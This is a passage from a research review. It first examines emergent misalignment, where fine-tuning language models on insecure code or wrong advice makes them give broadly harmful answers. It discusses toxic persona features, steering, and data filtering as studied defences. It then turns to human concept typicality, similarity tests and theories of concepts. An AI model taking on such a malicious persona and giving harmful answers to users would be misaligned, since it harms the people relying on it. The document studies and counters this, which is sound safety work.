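| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, insecure code is closer to the toxic features than secure code and causes more misalignment. Within the Gemma family, the insecure-code cosine and the number of misaligned answers both fall as the models get larger. But two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and the other two models don't follow this pattern. Llama has the highest cosine but only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss has a lower cosine than Gemma-2 9B but more misaligned answers. Across all five models, the correlation between the cosine and the number of misaligned answers is only about 0.03.

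The secure-code results are a bigger problem, because secure code produced 56 misaligned answers in Gemma-2 2B even though its features are no closer to the toxic ones than expected by chance. So more than half of that model's 97 misaligned answers after insecure code may have a cause unrelated to closeness. Subtracting the secure-code answers leaves 41 for the 2B model, 47 for the 9B and 6 for the 27B, so the counts no longer follow the order of the cosines even within the Gemma models.

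Comparisons between model families are weak evidence in either direction, because the SAEs differ in size and design, which can change the cosines. A comparison of datasets within Gemma-2 2B avoids this problem:

| Training data for Gemma-2 2B | Cosine with toxic features | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.209 | 97 |
| Incorrect health advice | 0.254 | 297 |
| Incorrect career advice | 0.270 | 419 |
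| Incorrect legal advice | 0.280 | 347 |

Here the order is nearly right, which is the paper's best evidence that the relation is graded. However, the evidence comes from four datasets, and most of the trend comes from the difference between code and advice. Model size also has a different effect for advice. The 9B model gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model for all three kinds of advice, with 546 for health, 503 for career and 538 for legal.

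### Layers and training time

In nearly every layer of Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the features of harmful training data were closer to the toxic features than those of harmless data were, and the difference was largest in the early layers. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that low-level representations provide the basis for misalignment. But many features in the earliest layers respond to single tokens, so some of the closeness there may come from vocabulary.

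They also followed Gemma-2 2B during training on insecure code, measuring at regular intervals how closely its activations on the eight test questions aligned with each group of features. Alignment with the insecure-code features rose quickly. It also rose for the toxic features, but stayed flat or fell for the secure-code features. The number of misaligned answers grew over the same period.

This partly fills the gap in the derivation, since the test questions contain no code. But the timing does not show that the insecure-code features strengthened the toxic ones. The two would also rise together if training strengthened the toxic features for some other reason and the insecure-code features strengthened as a result.

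### Filtering the training data

If closeness to toxic features causes the harm, removing the closest training examples should reduce it. Minegishi and colleagues tested this on a mixture of secure and insecure code by removing the half of the examples closest to the toxic features and training Gemma-2 2B on the rest. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the model predicts insecure code, so a lower figure means the model learned more of the original task.

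| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.70 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.77 |
| Half removed by a language model judge | 59 | 1.82 |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.76 |

The geometric filter reduced misaligned answers by 34.5%. In Gemma-2 9B, it reduced them from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced them to 53. The filter's advantage over the judge was only two answers, and the judge had unsuitable instructions to look for violence, hate, sexual content and criminal planning, and to ignore code that was merely badly written.

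Training on secure code alone gave 56 misaligned answers, almost the same as the 57 after filtering. The filter may therefore work mainly by separating insecure code from secure code, which could reduce the harm even if closeness doesn't cause it. However, the perplexity suggests that the filter kept a good deal of the insecure code. A better control would remove the same number of insecure examples, chosen at random.

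Minegishi and colleagues describe their analysis as "primarily correlational". They have not yet moved features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changes.

### Persona features

Another explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a representation of a bad character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They compared the strengths of 2.1 million SAE features on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, then steered along the 1,000 that had increased most.

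Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. In both cases, they limited the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. These experiments show that the features affect the harmful answers, which Minegishi and colleagues could not show with cosines.

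The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in the tests. The change was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

The ten features are associated in a graded way. Their directions are more similar than those of random features but not identical, and they have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors.

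*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later found similar features in four open models, and steering with them produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Its search of a million web documents for the source of these features found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature that weakens in misaligned models. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1%.

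Persona vectors don't need an SAE. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues built them by subtracting a model's activations under a prompt to be kind from those under a prompt to be evil. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such directions. Adding the vector during fine-tuning can prevent the shift because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model no longer has to move in that direction to fit the data.

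### Is there one shared direction?

If different kinds of bad training data all strengthen the same persona, they should change models in similar ways. There is some evidence that they do. Nadaf cites Arturi and colleagues, who found that training on different narrow tasks changes overlapping sets of directions in a model's weights, and Soligo and colleagues, who found nearly the same direction in the activations of separately trained models.

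*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity between misalignment directions depends on the training data. In the language model Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. These directions contain everything that distinguishes misaligned answers, including their format, so the medical and insecure-code directions could differ even if both models had strengthened the same persona feature.

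They also found a graded effect that doesn't involve toxic features. For each of 822 user prompts, they measured the distance in the original model between the prompt's activation and the average activation of the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Grouping the prompts and choosing the best layer probably made this correlation stronger, but the original models showed almost none (−0.07). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could also partly predict a model's alignment on each prompt from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

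This supports the general idea that training spreads to neighbours, but the neighbours here are prompts rather than features. It may also explain part of the difference between code and advice in Gemma-2 2B. Li, Dai and colleagues found that training on advice caused more misalignment than training on code with the same content, probably because the test questions are more like requests for advice.

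A model that had adopted an evil persona should be harmful whether or not a prompt resembled its fine-tuning data. When Li, Dai and colleagues instructed unmodified models to be evil, a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data had no consistent effect on how harmful the responses were. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona. However, fine-tuning could strengthen a persona more on some prompts than on others, so the result rules out a complete switch of persona but not a role for persona features.

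### Bystander or useful feature?

In both the geometric and persona explanations, harmful features become stronger and make the answers worse, but the explanations differ on why the features become stronger. In the geometric explanation, gradient spillover, a toxic feature becomes stronger only because its direction overlaps with that of the feature being trained. In the persona explanation, Wang and colleagues suggest that it becomes stronger because representing a careless or malicious author helps the model predict insecure code, which such an author is more likely to write.

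The two can also be parts of one explanation. The directions for insecure code and malicious speech may overlap because the model learned in its original training that the same people produce both. The overlap would then store that link, and the persona feature would extend it to other subjects.

Results from the educational version of the insecure code support the usefulness explanation over spillover. This version contains nearly the same code as the original, so training on it should strengthen the same features for file paths and permissions. Spillover alone would therefore make the two versions similarly harmful, but the educational version led to less harm. Usefulness can explain the difference because a responsible teacher could have written the educational version, so a malicious persona is less useful for predicting it. This argument is weaker because Nadaf did not reproduce the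 difference in Qwen.

An experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, comes closer to separating the two. They identified 20 SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B that control misalignment, then fine-tuned the model with a penalty whenever training pushed these features beyond their original strength in the harmful direction. For features whose increase is harmful, the penalty is

λ Σₖ ReLU(zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

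where zₖ is a feature's current strength, zₖ⁰ its strength in the original model, and λ the size of the penalty. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, misalignment fell by 93%, while performance on the narrow task, such as giving incorrect financial advice, fell by only about 4%. Penalising random features did not work.

The model could therefore learn the task without strengthening these features, as expected if they were bystanders. But misalignment gradually returned with longer training, and the researchers found other features in the same layer that could produce it. Such features may help with the task, so that training led the model to use them in another way, or spillover may have kept strengthening neighbours outside the penalised set.

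Nadaf found evidence against the simplest form of spillover. He had the unmodified Qwen model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious, and defined a persona subspace from the main directions in which the activations differed. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But preventing the weight updates from writing into the persona subspace had no effect (26.6%, versus 26.7% without the restriction). This restriction should have reduced misalignment if the cause was updates leaking directly into these directions.

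Removing the subspace from the activations also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the narrow domain. This fits the idea that the persona is useful for the task, although Nadaf notes that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent characters in general.

Researchers could test the two explanations against each other without a new model. They could compare each SAE feature's increase during fine-tuning with its cosine similarity to the insecure-code features, and with how much the training error falls when the feature is strengthened. If spillover is the main cause, harmless features with a high cosine should increase as much as toxic ones, even if the harmless ones don't help with the task.

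A more decisive experiment would change the association itself. Researchers could continue the original training of two copies of a model on text in which hostile comments appear beside insecure code, equally often for each copy. In the first copy's text, the person who wrote the code would make the comments, while in the second's, reviewers complaining about the code would make them. Only the first text would teach the model that people who write insecure code are hostile. After checking that the cosines were equal in both copies, the researchers would fine-tune both on the same insecure code. The copies should become equally misaligned if the spillover explanation is right, but the first should become more misaligned if the persona explanation is right.

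## Human tests of typicality and similarity, applied to models

Fine-tuning a model on one subject also affects related features and prompts. People generalise in a similar way. If they hear that robins have sesamoid bones, they expect the same of sparrows much more than of whales. How far they generalise a fact depends partly on how similar the items are and partly on each item's typicality, meaning how good an example of its category it is. Psychologists have standard tests of both, and researchers have given several of them to language models.

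### Typicality in people

In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had 209 English speakers rate 565 items in ten categories, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. They rated robins as better examples of birds than penguins, and chairs as better examples of furniture than vases. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) describes how typicality also predicts behaviour. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is, and they think of typical birds more readily when listing birds. They learn a new category faster from typical examples. They are also more convinced that a new fact applies to all birds when they learn it about robins than when they learn it about penguins.

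Typicality also affects inferences from a category to its members. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) cites Sloman's finding that people who learn something about birds in general apply it more confidently to robins than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds.

Rosch explained typicality by family resemblance. *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos, 2021) explains that the members of a category need not all share any one feature, as long as each has something in common with some of the others. Typical members share the most with the rest of the category and the least with other categories. Prototype theory, which grew out of this work, holds that people store a category as a central tendency, or prototype, and judge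 items by their similarity to it.

Rosch and Carolyn Mervis scored family resemblance by giving each feature one point for every member that has it, then adding up the points for each item's features. Here is a simplified example with four birds:

| Bird | Features and points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | feathers 4, flies 3, small 2, sings 2 | 11 |
| Sparrow | feathers 4, flies 3, small 2, sings 2 | 11 |
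| Eagle | feathers 4, flies 3, hunts 1 | 8 |
| Penguin | feathers 4, swims 1 | 5 |

If we write each bird as a list of ones and zeros, its family resemblance score is the dot product of its list with the sum of all four lists. Family resemblance therefore measures how close a member is to the centre of its category. By analogy, a language model's activations for typical birds should lie near the average for all birds.

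In 1985 Lawrence Barsalou found that an item's typicality in an ordinary category depends not only on how close it is to the centre, but also on how close it is to an ideal and how often people meet it as a member of that category. In categories that serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet, ideals and frequency predicted typicality but similarity to the other members did not. The ideal diet food has no calories, although the average one has some. Even a model whose concepts matched people's exactly might therefore not place its most typical items nearest the centre.

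A model can give human-like answers without having human-like activations. For example, it may have learned from its training text that robins are typical birds, and repeat this wherever "robin" lies in its activation space. The activations may also have a human-like arrangement that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would have to move an item's activation towards the centre of its category and see whether the model's answers change.

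### Typicality in models' answers

Misra and colleagues tested models from the GPT, BERT and related families by measuring the probability of "bird" after "A robin is a", and did the same for the rest of Rosch's 565 items. The correlation with human typicality ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. The ratings are averages over about 200 people and contain little noise, so a much higher correlation is probably possible. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words did about as well as several of the smaller networks, which suggests that part of the correlation comes from common phrases.

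The second test adapted the experiments on inference. It measured the probability that models assigned to "All birds can dax" after a sentence such as "Robins can dax", where "dax" is an invented verb. Two confounds accounted for 43% of the variation across 12,180 such pairs. The main one was a tendency to repeat the invented word even after an unrelated category, such as fruits. With both confounds removed, the match with human typicality was again modest.

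In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) repeated the first test on populations of models instead of single models. They made 50 variants of each of nine models by switching off a random tenth of the units, a technique called dropout, and gave every variant the same questions. Typicality correlated with the probability of the category word in nearly every category, though "tool" was an exception in three models. In categories whose members are common words, typicality explained up to about 20% of the variation in that probability (a correlation of 0.45).

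The correlations across all categories were weaker in the populations than in the original models, and Roberts and colleagues conclude that single models exaggerate human-like effects. But the variants are damaged copies of one network rather than separate individuals, and the damage itself could weaken the correlation, which disappeared at dropout rates above 0.5.

They also ruled out word frequency as an explanation, because typicality did not correlate with how often a word appeared in BERT's training data. This does not conflict with Barsalou's result, which concerned how often people meet something as a member of the category. The probability of "bird" is an indirect measure of typicality. People seldom write anything as obvious as "a sparrow is a bird", so a low probability need not mean that a model treats sparrows as atypical.

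Newer models can give ratings directly. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had twelve of them rate how characteristic a property is of a kind, rather than how typical an item is. People accept "ducks lay eggs" even though only females do, because laying eggs is part of what ducks are. Having a radio, in contrast, is merely common among cars. Three of the study's seven types of statement express the closer connection. All twelve models rated those three as more characteristic than the other four, and the order of the seven types followed people's ratings for nine models.

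Rodriguez and colleagues tested inference in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, asking questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Each set had 4,032 pairs, half of which named an item from outside the category. The models answered correctly about 79 to 90% of the time. Their probability of answering "yes" correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure derived from human choices, but only at 0.26 to 0.42 with one derived from text.

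These correlations are not directly comparable with those for typicality, because a model could score well here by distinguishing birds from cabinets without distinguishing robins from penguins. Some non-members were harder to distinguish from members. On the human measure, for example, a bee is more similar to birds in general (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). The models usually extended a property to members of the category, even dissimilar ones, but they were more likely to answer "yes" when similarity was higher.

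### Typicality in activations

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined where items lie in models' vector spaces. They combined Rosch's ratings with a later set by McCloskey and Glucksberg, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories, and took vectors for these items from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

They first grouped the vectors with k-means, which divides points into compact clusters, and compared the clusters with the human categories. They measured the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The score averaged about 0.45 for the input embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60 with only 340 million parameters. The older word embeddings also did well, as expected if word statistics alone can separate broad categories.

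The typicality test correlated human ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. Word embeddings and models that read text in both directions, such as BERT, reached about 0.25 to 0.40, while most models that generate text were below 0.15. Correlations were also lower in the layers that separated categories best than in the input embeddings.

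Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure. The claim about boundaries is well supported. The claim about internal structure depends on treating the word "bird" as the centre of the bird category, whereas family resemblance compares a robin with other birds. People use a category's name in different sentences from its members' names, which alone could move it away from the centre. A "typical–atypical" axis built from several pairs of opposites, like those for the semantic scales, might measure typicality better than a single cosine.

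The study also reports that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Its measure adds the information needed to identify an item's cluster to the spread of items within clusters, and the models' clusters scored better than the human categories. But the human data contain no coordinates, so the spread has to be measured in a model's own space. The models' clusters come from k-means, which chooses clusters to minimise that spread, so almost any grouping from another source would look less efficient. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether people and models follow different strategies.

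### Which is the odd one out?

Typicality concerns an item and its category. To compare whole systems of concepts, researchers often show people three objects and ask them to pick the one least like the other two. The third object provides context for judging how similar the other two are. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because tomato and milk are both food, but not if the third object is wine.

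A model of these choices gives each object i a list xᵢ of strengths on a few dozen dimensions, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product sᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ, and the probability that people pair i with j and reject k is

P(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

Suppose there are two dimensions, "food or drink" and "drink". Tomato is (1, 0), milk and wine are (1, 1), and table is (0, 0). Tomato and milk have a similarity of 1. When table is the third object, people pair tomato with milk 58% of the time. When wine replaces table, tomato and milk keep the same positions, but people pair them only 21% of the time because milk and wine have a similarity of 2.

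The main human dataset has 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people among photographs of 1,854 objects. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected as many choices from ChatGPT-3.5, which received written descriptions, and from Google's Gemini Pro Vision, which received the photographs. They fitted 66 dimensions to each set.

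| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted by the 66 dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Ceiling for that prediction | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 | 42 | – |

Guessing would predict 33.3% of choices correctly. The ceiling is below 100% because answers to the same question vary, so no fixed prediction can always be right. The first two rows show how well each set of dimensions fits the system it came from, rather than resemblance to people. The last row, which counts dimensions whose correlation with a human dimension exceeds 0.4, is better evidence of resemblance.

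People, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini all had dimensions for animals, food and technology. People also had dimensions for colours and shapes, such as red and tubular, and sometimes chose the odd one out by colour. ChatGPT-3.5 was given only descriptions of the objects, which may explain why it had no "red" dimension. Gemini saw the objects but still had no dimension for red or black. The models made some finer distinctions instead, such as separating vegetables from other food.

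Du and colleagues also compared models' answers with their activations, using every triplet of 48 objects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarities from answers and from activations matched the human similarities about equally well, at 0.51 and 0.49, but matched each other at only 0.55. In Qwen2-VL 7B, which handles images, the answers matched the human similarities at 0.70 and the activations at 0.42. These activations came from the part of Qwen that processes images, so they omit whatever its language part adds. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) predicted the human choices from LLaMA3 70B's representations, with accuracy below a ceiling of 67.7%.

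The similarities estimated from a model can also depend on the test used. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated similarities from a language model in several ways. Estimates from questions about triplets accounted for 80% of the variance in the distances estimated from people's triplet choices, while estimates from direct ratings of pairs accounted for only 14%. Human similarities were much more consistent across tests, so a close match on one test is not enough to show that a model has a human-like system of concepts.

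### Which models are most like people?

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 open models a related task. Each model answered 35,000 questions of the form "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?" about 128 of the same objects. The researchers built a map of the objects from each model's answers, rotated and scaled it to fit the human map, and measured how much of the variance in the human map it explained.

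Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a good match. Larger models also matched better, but the number of parameters had no significant effect once the analysis included other properties, such as layer width. GPT-5.4 was less human-like on this measure than some much weaker open models, and a set of older word embeddings did surprisingly well.

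Instruction tuning may have its effect partly by making the model better at answering questions. A model without this training is more likely to misunderstand the request or answer at random, which would make its map noisier even if its concepts were the same. Comparing activations before and after instruction tuning would help show whether the concepts themselves also changed.

Models' placement of objects matched people's more closely when the objects were typical or concrete, and less closely when their names had several meanings. If this holds generally, tests that use only familiar, typical items will make models look more human-like than they are.

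### Object dimensions in vision networks

Networks trained only on images differ from people in another way. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the odd-one-out method to VGG-16, an image classifier. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so the researchers calculated 20 million choices from its activations for 24,102 images, each time pairing the two images whose activations had the largest dot product. Although the results take the form of choices, they are evidence about activations.

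The analysis found 70 dimensions in the network and 68 in people. The network's similarities between objects correlated with people's at 0.55. The human dimensions captured 91% of the explainable variance in the human data, so noise in that data does not explain the gap. The best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80, but even close matches could be misleading. For example, the network's "animal" dimension was also strong for cages and mesh, and weak for some pictures of animals. Raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, but judged more of the network's to be about appearance or a mixture of the two.

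Mahner and colleagues also changed the colour, shape or background of images and measured the effect on the network's dimensions. These experiments show what a dimension responds to, but not whether the network's classifications depend on it.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported a method for making vision models organise objects more as people do, and found that it also made the models more robust and better at generalising.

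### Building a category from shared properties

Comparing finished models cannot show what caused a resemblance. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) created categories by mixing sentences about eight invented things into the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The eight things formed a three-level tree, and those on the same branch shared properties, but no sentence named the categories. All the words were invented, so the models could not have been trained on them before.

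One member of the lowest category also had a property that the text never mentioned for its partner. After training, the models gave the partner a higher probability of having that property than of having properties of things in other categories. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. Clustering the activations of OLMo 2 1B also recovered the whole tree after training, which it could not do before.

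Shared properties were therefore enough to create both human-like inferences and a matching geometry. The inferences faded once the sentences stopped, and they were weaker in larger models trained on the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise less because they memorise the individual facts quickly.

The experiment does not test typicality, because every member of a category inherits the same number of shared properties, so none is a better example than the others. A tree in which some members share more properties than others, as robins share more with other birds than penguins do, would test Rosch's account directly. The training also changed the answers and the activations together, so the experiment cannot show that the answers depend on the geometry.

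### Moving an item towards the centre

Few studies have changed activations to test such a dependence, and those that come closest did not test typicality itself. Rodriguez and colleagues questioned four models and also searched for the part of an activation that controls whether a model extends a property from a category to an item. Their method, distributed alignment search, copies part of the activation from one question into another and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. The part that controlled the answer reflected both category membership and similarity, so the models do not seem to represent the two separately. But the copying replaces one question's content with another's rather than moving an item gradually towards a category's centre.

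In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) steered five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters while the models listed animals. Like people, the models named animals in clusters, such as several sea creatures in a row. The researchers added a direction for a different category in the middle of a cluster and checked whether the next animal belonged to that category. In Gemma 2 9B, it did up to 68% of the time with the average direction for the category's members, and up to 45% with the direction for a related word such as "water".

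The 68% came from steering at layer 40 of 42. The researchers had built the direction from the vectors that the model uses to score words, so adding it this late raises the scores of those animals almost directly. The 45% is more informative because "water" is not itself an animal and the steering came ten layers before the end. In both cases, the steering changed which category the model chose from next, but not how it judged a particular animal.

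A direct test would start from the activation h for "penguin" and the average activation c for other birds, and move the first part of the way towards the second:

h′ = h + t(c − h)

with t between 0 and 1. If closeness to the centre matters, a larger t should make the model rate penguins as more typical and extend facts about penguins more readily to all birds. Moving "penguin" the same distance towards "ostrich", another atypical bird, should do less. Random pushes of equal size should do little, a control that *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) includes in a similar design for one-digit and two-digit numbers. The researchers would also need to check that the model still describes penguins as flightless birds that swim. Otherwise the push may simply have made it mistake the penguin for a robin.

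## Theories of human concepts, compared with feature geometry

Moving a network's representation of "penguin" towards that of the average bird would test prototype theory. Other theories of human concepts also make predictions about activations and feature directions, and some of these predictions conflict. Spreading activation, conceptual spaces and distributed representation all treat associations as graded. Jerry Fodor and his co-authors objected that graded associations can't explain how people combine concepts.

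### Spreading activation

Collins and Loftus (1975) treat each concept as a node in a network, with links of different strengths. "Fire engine", for example, has links to "ambulance", "truck", "fire" and "red". Ortony (1977), in *Remembering and Understanding Jaberwocky and Small-Talk*, lists the assumptions that Collins and Loftus added to an earlier model by Ross Quillian. When a person thinks of a concept, activation spreads outwards from it and weakens with distance. The spreading continues for at least as long as the person is processing the concept, and the activation fades over time. Activation from different sources adds up, and a threshold determines whether the paths from two concepts count as meeting.

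The theory explains priming, in which people recognise "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor". It also predicts priming across two links, so "lion" should speed up responses to "stripes" because activation can pass through "tiger". In 1986 Balota and Lorch found this effect when people read words aloud, but not when they decided whether a string of letters was a word. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, found it in word decisions too.

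Feature directions alone predict something different. Suppose "lion" and "tiger" have a cosine of 0.5, as do "tiger" and "stripes", while "lion" and "stripes" are perpendicular. If a network reads every feature along its own direction, a push of one unit along "lion" raises the reading for "tiger" by 0.5 and leaves "stripes" unchanged. If the same numbers are link strengths in a spreading-activation network, "tiger" passes on half of what it receives, so "stripes" gets 0.25. With W as the table of link strengths and a as the initial activation, the total after two steps is

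a + δWa + δ²W²a

where δ is the share that survives each step (1 in this example). The cosine corresponds only to the middle term.

However, training can store the indirect link in advance, as it did for the months in Karkada and colleagues' experiment. "Lion" and "stripes" both appear near "tiger", so a language model may give their features a positive cosine and need no intermediate step when it runs. To test this, researchers could push an activation towards "lion" while cancelling any rise along "tiger" in the later layers. If the effect on "stripes" disappeared, it must have passed through "tiger".

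Language models use intermediate steps. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) examined questions that require two facts, found several possible intermediate answers represented at once in the middle layers, and compared this with spreading activation. The Llama model that Feucht and colleagues studied also worked in steps when it calculated months. That case fits spreading activation less well, because the question, not the strength of the month's associations, determined the next step.

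Other researchers simulate spreading activation outside the language model. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) builds a network from language models' word associations, activates one word and records how much activation reaches another. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) uses the same approach to compare biases in models and people. Because the activation spreads in the simulation, any match with human priming is evidence about the models' answers rather than about activity in their layers.

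Spreading activation and semantic axes also represent opposites differently. "Hot" makes people think of "cold", so in the theory they must have a strong positive link, but moving towards "hot" on a hot–cold axis means moving away from "cold". Both can be true of the same model, because the two words appear in similar contexts and may have similar vectors, while the axis is the difference between those vectors. Two strongly associated words can therefore lie at opposite ends of a scale.

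### Conceptual spaces

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors places concepts in a space whose axes are quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight and brightness. Dimensions that people can't judge separately form a domain. For example, hue, saturation and brightness form the colour domain. A property such as "red" is a region in one domain. A concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste, and context determines how much each domain counts.

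Gärdenfors's main claim is that natural properties occupy convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points x and y:

(1 − t)x + ty, with t between 0 and 1

If two shades are red, any shade between them should be red too. This property, called convexity, would make concepts easier to learn. Assigning each point to the nearest of a few prototypes, by ordinary distance, always produces convex regions, so a person would only have to remember the prototypes.

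If a network reads a feature with a linear probe and a threshold, the feature's region is always convex, because when the dot products w·x and w·y are both above the threshold, so is the dot product of w with every point between x and y. The regions where a language model's last layer favours a particular word are convex for the same reason. Testing for convexity is therefore informative only in earlier layers, where the rest of the network could produce more complicated boundaries. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, by Lenka Tětková and colleagues, measured convexity across layers in networks for images, sound, text and other data. Category regions were approximately convex, and fine-tuning generally made them more so.

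Circular concepts need a different definition of "between". On the idealised circle of months, the midpoint of January and May lies in the direction of March but is only half as far from the centre as the months are. The midpoint of January and July is the centre itself, which corresponds to no month. Gärdenfors instead measures along the dimension, so the hues between two colours are those on the arc that joins them. Researchers would therefore have to find the right dimension before testing convexity in a network.

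Conceptual spaces can also contain graded associations, but as correlations between properties across objects rather than angles between axes. If redder apples tend to be sweeter, colour and sweetness correlate within the concept "apple", although they belong to different domains. On a strict reading, axes from different domains should be perpendicular. The semantic scales in language models don't obviously fit this, since many pairs of axes aren't perpendicular. A defender of conceptual spaces could reply that "kind" and "beautiful" belong to one evaluative domain, which is plausible given the large evaluation factor in human ratings. Size and temperature would be a fairer test because they clearly belong to different domains.

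### Distributed representation

In 1986, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described concepts as patterns of activity across many units, with each unit used in many concepts. Related concepts have overlapping patterns, so in their example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will also think it more likely that gorillas do.

The arithmetic is simple. Let c be the pattern for chimpanzees and g the pattern for gorillas. A new "likes onions" unit starts with weights of zero and has to learn to give 1 for chimpanzees. The smallest weights that do this are c/‖c‖², so its response to gorillas is

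(c·g) / ‖c‖²

If the patterns have the same length, this is their cosine.

Rogers and McClelland used simulated networks of this kind to explain children's learning in *Semantic Cognition* (2004). Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, then worked out the whole course of learning exactly for a simpler network. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, and learns to list an item's properties. Their example has four items:

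| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this table into a sum of simpler ones. Each has a strength s (the singular value), a vector v that gives every item a position, and a vector u that gives every property a weight. Up to a common scale factor, the strengths and positions are:

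| Distinction | Strength | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four | 2.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Animal–plant | 1.73 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bird–fish | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree–flower | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Animal–plant is stronger than bird–fish because it involves all four items and six properties, while bird–fish involves only two of each.

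### Broad distinctions first

If the network's weights start near zero, the time it needs to learn a distinction is about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

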